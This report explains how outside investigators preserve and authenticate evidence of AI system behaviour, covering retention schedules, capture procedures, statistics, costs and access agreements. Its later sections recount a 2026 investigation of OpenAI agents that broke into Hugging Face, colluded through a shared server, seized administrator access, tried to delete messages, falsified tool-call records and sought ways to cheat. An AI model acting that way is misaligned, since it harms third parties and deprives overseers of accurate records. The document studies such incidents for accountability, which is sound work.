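Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice on 1 March 2027. The user deletes the conversation on 10 March, the developer retires the model on 1 June, and an outsider asks for the evidence on 1 July. The table applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's late-2026 retention schedules to this case. The business in the example either gives staff a chat product or has built its own chatbot on the API.

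| Record on 1 July | Consumer account | Business account | Zero-retention account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's copy of the text | Gone by 9 April | Gone by 31 March (API) or 9 April (chat product) | Never stored |
| The text, if Anthropic's filters flagged it | Possibly, until March 2029 | Possibly, until March 2029 | No published period |
| Anthropic's scores for a flagged chat | Possibly, until March 2034 | Possibly, until March 2034 | No published period |
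| Copy outside the developer | The user's, if saved before 10 March | The business's own logs, if it kept any | The business's own logs, if it kept any |
| Working model | No | No | No |

One exception is OpenAI's stored conversations, which remain until the business deletes them. Another is covered Claude models, which by default require customers to accept 30 days' retention, so the last column would normally match the one beside it.

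The notice of retirement doesn't give investigators enough time either. If the model were Claude and Anthropic gave its minimum of 60 days' notice, Anthropic would announce the retirement on 2 April. The API copy would have been deleted by 31 March, and anyone who wanted the consumer copy would have at most a week to get it. A court can order a developer to suspend deletion, but that can't recover text already deleted or never stored.

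### Why the periods are short, and what that costs

OpenAI mainly defends short retention on privacy grounds. When *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs sought to make it keep users' chats indefinitely, OpenAI objected in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that this conflicted with its promise to delete them within 30 days. OpenAI had an interest in limiting what the plaintiffs could search, but the privacy argument is still serious, because people tell chatbots about their health and their families, and very few of those conversations will ever matter to an investigation.

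Any text a company stores can leak, and storing it costs money. Under Anthropic's new scheme, the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Anthropic also found that businesses that let another company hold their data have to notify their own clients and update contracts.

These reasons apply much less to the records missing from the schedules. A developer could keep every version of its system prompt, with the dates it was in use, and a list of which model answered requests under each name on each date, without storing anything users wrote. Both records would take up very little space and would help establish what system an app user was talking to.

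Thirty days of API traffic may be enough to detect an ongoing attack, but lawsuits and published studies often begin many months after the events, when the developer has deleted its routine copies. The remaining data is a biased sample, because the developer keeps flagged content much longer than the rest. Someone studying how well Anthropic's filters worked on API traffic six months earlier might find many of the harmful requests the filters caught, but almost none of those they missed.

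## Recording a system's behaviour before access ends

Developers delete their routine copies quickly, so an outsider who wants a full record of a system's behaviour usually has to make it while the system still runs. According to *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026), nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, when the company announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue the model. Any researchers who had kept only their scores then had to collect the outputs again before Codex was shut down, or lose them.

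### The procedure in order

Investigators should first write down the questions they expect to face, since different claims need different records. Suppose that, before OpenAI shuts down `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` on 14 January 2027, a charity wants to show how often that snapshot gives dangerous advice about painkillers. The charity needs repeated runs to estimate the frequency, and a written rule for scoring answers as dangerous. It should write the rule before reading any answers, or critics may reasonably suspect that it fitted the rule to the results.

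Investigators should next list what will disappear, in date order. In early December 2026, the list might start with the first GPT-5 snapshot (11 December) and Gemini 4 Argon (15 December), followed by the last GPT-4o snapshots (14 January) and perhaps Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February at the earliest). Investigators should copy existing chats, logs and files first, because these can disappear sooner than any model. Certain files expire after 48 hours, and a developer may close an account without warning. Investigators should record behaviour in apps next, since apps offer no fixed snapshots. They should also save the developer's notices, terms of service and any published system prompt, which takes only a few minutes.

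The investigators put their prompts in a numbered file and stop editing it. The file should include the prompts that first produced the behaviour, a larger group chosen by a stated rule, and some harmless questions to confirm the set-up works. If someone finds a mistake later, they should correct it in a new version and keep the old one.

A short pilot can catch faults that would spoil the whole run. When Sarkar tested 11 models with a limit of 1,500 tokens on each reply (a token is a word or part of a word), eight returned unusable answers. With a limit of 8,000, all eight gave valid ones.

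For each call, the program should save the following before it does anything else with the reply.

| What to save | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Model name requested, and the name in the reply | An alias or a redirect may have sent the request to a different model |
| Date and time with time zone, and the provider's address | Places the call before or after a change, and separates resellers from the developer |
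| Every setting, including defaults, output limit and time-out | Others need the same settings to repeat or compare the test |
| System prompt, earlier messages, tool definitions and tool results | Any of these could have caused the answer |
| The whole reply as received, with any reasoning text, stop reason and filter notices | A later reader may need a detail that seemed unimportant |
| Response and request identifiers | The developer can use them to find its own copy |
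| Failed calls and their error messages | Leaving them out can distort a rate |

Sarkar added the option to save raw outputs partway through his study, so he has them for only 20 of the 22 prompts he measured, and one of the eight models in his ranking is missing from part of his analysis. A program that records outputs should not save the account's API key, because anyone who received the records could use it to run up charges.

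A consumer app shows few of these details. An investigator can record the screen while showing the model menu, custom instructions and memory settings, then opening a new chat, and note the subscription plan, country and app version. The browser's network log may include a model name that the page doesn't display. It also contains login cookies, which the investigator has to remove before sharing the file.

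Each prompt needs more than one call, because in Sarkar's study the repeated answers did not all list the same items in 72% of prompt-model pairs. It is best to shuffle the order of the calls and spread them over several days. Otherwise a server fault on one afternoon could affect every answer to one prompt and none to the others.

While the old model and its successor are both available, the investigators should run the same prompts on each, on the same days and with the same settings where the successor accepts them. They need to keep the individual answers, because similar overall scores can hide large differences. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths questions. Their scores were only 0.58 percentage points apart, yet on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. Singh also analysed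 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its compressed version. In 145 of them the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those 145 the model and its compressed version got different questions right.

Investigators should store copies outside the account under test and the developer's other services. Someone who tests Gemini and keeps the results in Google Drive could lose both if Google suspended the account. Another person or institution should hold at least one copy. After the shutdown, it is worth sending one more request and saving the error, since the host that Sarkar used returned an explicit retirement date and a reference number.

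### How many runs to make

Suppose the charity runs a prompt *n* times and never sees the dangerous advice. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this happening in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. With 300 runs and no dangerous answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

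If the advice does appear, the usual approximate margin of error for an observed rate *p* in *n* runs is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 5% in 300 runs, this is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/300), or about 2.5 percentage points either way. The uncertainty is larger on the upper side when a rate is low, so a more exact method gives a range of roughly 3% to 8%.

| Runs | Upper bound if the behaviour never appears | Margin if it appears in 5% of runs |
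|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 5.5 points (too rough to rely on) |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.4 points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs, so 300 runs is a reasonable compromise for most purposes. A regulator concerned about a rare but catastrophic answer would need many more, because a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly not appear in 300.

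These figures apply to one prompt on one snapshot with one group of settings. If the charity runs 40 prompts 300 times each and never sees the behaviour, it can put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate for each prompt considered separately. To cover all 40 prompts at once with 95% confidence, it has to raise the bound to about 2.2%, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with the number of bounds.

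The results are much weaker evidence about prompts the charity didn't try. Even if none of the 40 can ever trigger the advice, and the charity drew them at random from a larger collection, up to about 7% of that collection might still do so. Using the same 12,000 calls to run 400 prompts 30 times each would reduce the 7% to less than 1%, but the upper bound on how often each prompt might trigger the advice would rise to about 10%. Testing many prompts is better for finding where a problem occurs. Once a prompt is known to cause trouble, repeating it many times gives a better estimate of how often it does.

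Comparing two models takes more runs than most people expect. If the old model gives dangerous advice in 15 of 300 runs and the new one in 6 of 300, the rate appears to have fallen from 5% to 2%. The margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 2.9 points, so the improvement is barely distinguishable from chance.

Showing that two versions are equally good takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. If *d* is the share of questions that only one version gets right and *m* is the largest difference the tester will tolerate, Singh's method requires about 6.2 × *d*/*m*² questions. This assumes that the two are equally good and gives the test an 80% chance of confirming it. In the 1,707 comparisons, *d* was typically 12%, so confirming that the versions differ by no more than two percentage points would take 1,855 questions, compared with 7,722 if the two sets of answers were treated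 as unrelated. A successor model probably disagrees with its predecessor more often than a compressed copy does. If *d* were 30%, the tester would need about 4,600 questions.

### What 12,000 calls cost

Running 40 prompts 300 times each takes 12,000 calls. Developers charge by the token, at different rates for input and output. The table assumes 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call. Its last column adds 4,000 tokens of reasoning, which developers bill as output. One model in Sarkar's pilot tests produced over 18,000 characters of reasoning for a single answer, so 4,000 tokens is high but realistic. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* in mid-November 2026, and the others from OpenAI's *Pricing* in late September.

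| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 12,000 calls | With reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $90 | Does not apply |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $420 | $2,820 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $168 | $1,128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $84 | $564 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $4.20 | $28.20 |

For GPT-4o, for example, 12 million input tokens at $2.50 per million cost $30, and 6 million output tokens at $10 per million cost $60. Both companies charge half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Using tools can cost extra. One web search per call would add $120 at either company's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, not including the charge for the text of the results.

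Running a successor as well roughly doubles the cost, but the charity could probably record both GPT-4o and a mid-priced replacement for a few hundred dollars. Time is a bigger constraint. At ten seconds a call, 12,000 calls take 33 hours one after another, or under two hours if the program can run 20 at once. Scoring will take longer if people have to read the answers, but they can do that after the model has gone, so a team short of time should collect the answers first.

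### Showing that a record is genuine

A saved transcript is normally a text file that anyone could edit. Several methods can make it harder to dispute, and they work best together.

A hash shows whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. With a standard method such as SHA-256, altering a single character produces a different hash. Investigators can hash each saved call separately, put the hashes in one list, and then hash the list. Publishing that final hash commits them to every record without revealing any. If one record contains someone's medical details, they can withhold it and still prove that the others are unchanged. But an outsider could guess the contents of a short, predictable record and check the guess against its hash, so investigators should add a random string to each record before hashing it.

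Because a hash carries no date, the investigator sends it to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the file. In the European Union, the law presumes that the date on a "qualified" timestamp, issued by an approved provider, is accurate. A timestamp shows that the file existed by the stated time. To show that it was created after a certain time, investigators can include in the file an unpredictable value, such as one of the random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every minute.

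Depositing the records with a research data archive such as Zenodo gives them a public date and ensures that an independent organisation holds a copy. Depositing the prompts, scoring rule and planned number of runs before the first run is even more useful. Otherwise an investigator could timestamp ten versions of a study and later publish only the one with the most alarming results.

A second person can watch the test or, preferably, repeat it from their own account. They need enough runs to be likely to see the behaviour. If it occurs in 5% of runs, they need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

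Some apps let users create a share link to a page on the developer's own site that displays a conversation. Because the developer hosts the page, it is harder to forge than a screenshot. The page may leave out custom instructions, though, so it may not show that a user's instructions led the chatbot to give a shocking answer. The link can also stop working if the user or the developer deletes the conversation. A web archive may preserve a copy, but the investigator should check that the saved page contains the text, because many archives have trouble with pages that load their contents by script.

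The strongest method available to an outsider is a cryptographic proof that text came from a particular web server. With an ordinary secure connection, the user can be sure that a reply came from, say, OpenAI's server, but can't prove it to anyone else. The user and the server share the same secret keys, so the user could have made up the reply. Tools such as TLSNotary split the user's keys between the user and an independent verifier, so that the user can't forge a reply alone. After the server answers, the user commits to the encrypted conversation, and the verifier confirms it. The user can then reveal the relevant parts while hiding the API key.

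The value of such a proof depends on the verifier's independence and on what the user hides. If the user reveals the answer but hides the system prompt, the proof can't show whether the user told the model to write that answer.

| Method | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Nobody has changed the file since the hash | When that was, or that the contents were true |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | That the contents were true |
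| Archive deposit | The archive has held this version since a certain date | That the contents were true |
| Second witness | Another person saw the output or obtained it themselves | Which model the server ran, or that the witness is independent |
| Share link | The developer's site shows this conversation | What custom instructions, memory or settings shaped it |
| Proof of web origin | A particular server sent this text | Which model wrote it, or what the hidden parts contained |

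For a study of 12,000 calls, a timestamped list of hashes and an archive deposit take little effort and rule out later tampering, but the investigator could still have invented the data at the start. That is much less likely if a witness repeats a random selection of the prompts and finds similar rates. Proofs of web origin take more effort and are best reserved for single answers that somebody is likely to contest.

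The developer's logs would settle many of these disputes. An investigator who saved the request identifiers can ask the company to look up the matching records, but the company has to receive the inquiry before it routinely deletes the logs, and it may refuse.

### Detecting a silent change of model

None of these methods shows which model wrote an answer. A developer or reseller can change the model or its surrounding software without changing the model's name, so the first and last weeks of a capture may describe different systems. Faults can have the same effect. In 2025, errors in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives this example. It is one of two studies by overlapping teams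 that tested inexpensive ways to detect such changes.

The earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), used the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. It monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) for over four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the leading candidates for that token. These values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only shifts that were large and far outside the endpoint's normal variation.

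The tests detected 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. Its `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` appeared steady from June to December 2025, while a GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure service changed once. The results give some support to relying on OpenAI's dated snapshots, though changes too small to reach the detection threshold could have been missed.

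Nobody outside the companies can confirm what happened in most of these cases. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to the researchers' questions, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new server software.

In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of additional training, at a cost of about 14 cents a year for hourly checks. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many providers' models, returned the probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output, which made the test more expensive there.

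The method in the 2026 study requires only the model's output text. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its response with either of two words. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but when two words are nearly tied, tiny variations in the computation make it switch between them. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives only one of the words.

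The researchers used up to five tied prompts, each with two about equally likely answers. They sampled each prompt 50 times at the start, then three times a day. If nothing has changed, the three daily answers to one prompt will all match about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about one in a thousand, which explains why the team used several. They counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

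Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The hosting company Together AI had publicly announced one of the changes, which redirected an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. The team chose inexpensive endpoints, so the result is weak evidence of how often the leading developers change their flagship models.

This method also needs a temperature at or near zero, so investigators can't use it on Claude 4.7 and later, for which Anthropic accepts only the default temperature. It fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because investigators then can't see the first word the model writes. The researchers ran into this problem with two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock.

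Other tests compare an API with a trusted reference. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) statistically compares two collections of answers, using only the answers themselves. Outputs saved in December can therefore serve as the reference for a test in March if the prompts and settings match. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the API's answers with those of an authentic copy that the tester runs. That requires the weights, so outsiders can use it only for open-weight models. Passing either test shows that the outputs are "statistically consistent" with the reference, as *DiFR* (2025) puts it, but doesn't prove that the weights are identical.

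A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty either, because honest providers often add a default system prompt or adjust how the model samples its words. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish such changes from the practice of secretly sending some requests to another model. Its method first corrects for shifts that affect all the answers, then counts how many answers still look unlikely to have come from the claimed model.

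After a model is retired, some resellers may claim they still offer it. *KBF* (2026) describes a way to check a suspect reseller against the developer's official API, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. After that API closes, the check is possible only if somebody saved the official model's answers beforehand.

The simplest precaution is to send the same few prompts every day of the capture and watch for a lasting shift in the answers. If one appears, the investigators should analyse the calls before and after it separately. They should also check that the model name in each reply and the price on the bill match the model they requested.

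### How captures fail

The most common record of a disturbing answer is probably a screenshot, which is often nearly useless as evidence. It may show the app's name but rarely shows the model snapshot, settings, custom instructions or earlier messages. Anyone can also use the browser's built-in tools to change the words on a web page before taking the picture. A screenshot is still worth keeping as a lead, particularly if the user can also export the whole chat before the developer deletes it.

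Keeping only the striking outputs hides how often they occur. If a tester runs a prompt 300 times but keeps and publishes only the three worst answers, a reader can't tell whether the model fails 1% of the time or every time, and the 297 missing answers may be impossible to collect again. Saving everything takes little space, since 12,000 calls of the size assumed here would come to roughly 100 megabytes.

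Publishing scores without the outputs prevents anyone else from checking the scoring. Singh audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of the 16 eligible sources had released the models' answers to the individual questions behind its claim, although three had released answers for other tasks. Five reported too little for Singh to assess the claim numerically, and ten of the other 11 had used enough questions. The sample is small, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

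The scoring method can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. In a small exploratory test on one model, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text, and measured accuracy on the same text rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the model had become unavailable and only the first score had survived, nobody could have discovered the problem.

Records of real users' conversations may contain names, health details or messages from other people. In Europe, data protection law applies to whoever holds such records, and an investigator can't easily withdraw a public deposit if someone objects. Invented prompts that resemble the real ones are safer. When the original conversation is the evidence, investigators can keep it under restricted access and publish a redacted copy with a hash of the original.

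Terms of service can limit how investigators record a system and what they do with the recordings. OpenAI's consumer terms have long forbidden users to extract output from ChatGPT automatically, so investigators should make large captures through the API and record the app by hand. Harmful test prompts may also break a usage policy, and the developer may close the investigator's account before the work is finished. Some programmes that permit such tests restrict what participants may publish. Investigators should read the terms before they start and save a dated copy, since the developer may change them before anyone challenges the evidence.

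## What outside investigators can see and keep

Developers sometimes let outside investigators examine server-side records and unreleased models. The investigators normally sign an agreement first, and its terms determine what they can keep after access ends.

### Terms that decide what an investigator keeps

| Term | What it does | What the investigator may be left with |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | Forbids sharing non-public information, often long after the work ends | Records they can't show to anyone |
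| Deletion clause | Requires them to destroy or return the developer's data | Their conclusions, and any notes the clause exempts |
| On-premises work | Confines the data to the developer's offices or computers | Whatever the developer lets them take away |
| Redaction right | Lets the developer remove passages before publication | A public report without some of its evidence |
| Publication approval | Lets the developer block the whole report | Findings that nobody else can read |
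| Account suspension | Ends access under the terms of service | Only the copies they saved elsewhere |

Some agreements that let the developer redact the report also let investigators tell readers that something is missing, and others don't. Where the developer can block publication, the public may never learn that an investigation took place. If investigators have to delete their data and somebody disputes the findings a year later, only the developer still has the data. Investigators can ask to keep hashes of the files they examined, so that they can check whether any copies the developer produces later match those files.

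Developers set these terms because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Copies held outside the company can also leak. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its API keys and later probed its infrastructure, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, according to its *Updates*.

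METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes a leak less likely, but few colleagues can check the evidence.

### Testing without an agreement

Most outside researchers have only an ordinary account, which they may lose if their test prompts break the developer's usage policy. Automated systems can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the ban in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024).

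Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. A university or another trusted body could vouch for them in advance, or the developer could let them appeal suspensions through an independent process. Longpre and colleagues didn't think developers' own access programmes were an adequate substitute, partly because the developer chooses who takes part.

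Attackers could pose as researchers. Vouching for researchers in advance deals with this better than appeals do, but it favours people at well-known institutions. Anyone can appeal, but the developer may retire the model before the researcher gets the account back.

Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. In August 2024 Anthropic announced an invitation-only programme that pays researchers to find ways past its safety filters. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others, published standard wording for an AI research safe harbour in January 2026, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

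A developer that has promised not to sue researchers may still suspend their accounts. Before starting, researchers should check whether the developer's policy protects them from suspension as well as legal action, and ask in writing for permission if it doesn't.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared software server, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

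*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. OpenAI had requested the one about whether the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

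The team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On the morning after the first visit, OpenAI sent the team's half-written draft and some supporting material to the team members' own accounts. The published report contains only short extracts from the transcripts, so anyone else who wants to check them depends on OpenAI.

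The investigators' record of their own work also has gaps. They list several searches they ran on the first visit, then mention "some other sweeps we no longer recall". They also lacked time to repeat some early analyses on the larger dataset they received later.

### How they found that transcripts were missing

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and a dump of 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. Many entries were fragments of files, and the dump contained over 70,000 distinct messages and files.

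OpenAI had selected these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. This is a reasonable way to find relevant transcripts quickly, but it tends to miss parts of the attack that nobody yet knows about. The investigators said in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but said they could proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble.

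On their second visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much was missing from their transcripts. The message board was a separate record of the same events, so each message on it should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found the agents that wrote only three of those 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then searched for the agents behind about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of the messages. Allowing for agents its search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the activity.

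OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time it had used a simpler search for any transcript from the test that mentioned the message board's address during the week of the attack. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them. They identified a likely author for six more and found no author for the last. They concluded that the new set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's messages and captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

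The investigators learned only on the third visit, from the wider set, that agents had falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts, in every detected case as a small test. The wider set also let them work out how the agents' largest joint projects had developed. They had been prepared to publish after the second visit, without either finding.

Other investigators can use this method wherever two systems recorded the same events. A company's chatbot logs might include conversations missing from the model developer's records, or the reverse. The method can't detect an event that neither system recorded.

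### What the surviving records could not show

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the actions in it had no timestamps. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error of hours could reverse the apparent order of events, so that an agent that followed others appeared to have started the activity. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions as a check.

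**Lost passages.** Each agent worked inside a container, a closed-off software environment. When a container reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and the transcript lost the passage in between. The investigators estimate that resets removed from the transcripts 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. An unknown share of transcripts also appear to stop early.

In late June, agents left one another messages on an earlier board. On 6 July, after discovering that agents had administrator access to the server, OpenAI replaced it with a new one, which OpenAI says erased everything on that board. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date. Beyond that, they had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing nothing critical. Replacing the server was a sensible security measure, but copying it first would have preserved the messages.

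OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July agents had again gained control of the system that ran the board, and could probably have altered or deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, and they think it unlikely that agents changed the record much. They can't rule it out, because they had no transcripts from those last days. A log that agents could not alter would have shown whether any messages were changed or deleted.

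**Reasoning.** The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, which OpenAI normally hides. The investigators quoted over 100 passages in their private report. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left out one passage because it wasn't among the thirty and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. The brackets show readers which wording is the investigators' own, but nobody outside can check whether a paraphrase is fair.

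**The main model.** About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the attack. The investigators therefore couldn't run the experiments that could best explain the agents' behaviour. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the investigators think this drove them to look for ways to cheat. They could have tested this by running the model on possible and impossible tasks and comparing the results. The encrypted model still exists, so OpenAI may be able to allow such tests later if it keeps a working copy.

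Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The team's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

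### Whether this was a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues think the investigation "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI let outside investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way, showed them over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and twice invited them back to fill gaps. It also raised the limits on how fast they could run its models, and they could not have analysed the data in time without the higher limits.

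A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity. The commenter also thought that, if such models really do scheme together, it was "laughably unacceptable" to have one analyse an attack in which it had taken part. Another commenter agreed that the limits were surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return when the first data proved insufficient.

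OpenAI controlled the terms, as critics have said. It chose the dates and the first transcripts, decided whether to supply more, and could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they said at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but they acknowledge that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions.

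METR's favourable verdict makes most sense when compared with the usual alternative, in which a company investigates itself and publishes what it likes. The critics compare the investigation with something closer to an air accident inquiry, where investigators don't need the airline's permission to examine the wreckage. By that standard, the greatest weakness is that the third visit depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The number of agents involved is better supported than the account of why they attacked, because the number rests on two records that largely agree, while the account relies more on the agents' own reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of it.

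### What METR asks for after an incident

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its own proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. METR also asks for interviews with staff, and for either complete transcripts or the agents' environments. It wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally to retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower reports first.

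At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigators neither searched the training data nor tested its effects.

In October, METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

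### METR's later work at Anthropic

METR's access has grown quickly. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier Alignment Forum post, quotes METR as saying that it had tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI informally but had no formal arrangements or access commitments. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

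Its terms with Anthropic then changed within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, was done under terms that predated Anthropic's announcement of 15 October. Those terms let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report.

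In that announcement, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

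| Engagement | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the message-board dump, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic, misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Anthropic, review of automated research, November 2026 | The private risk report, other internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended on it |
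| Anthropic, employee-like access, announced October 2026 | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |

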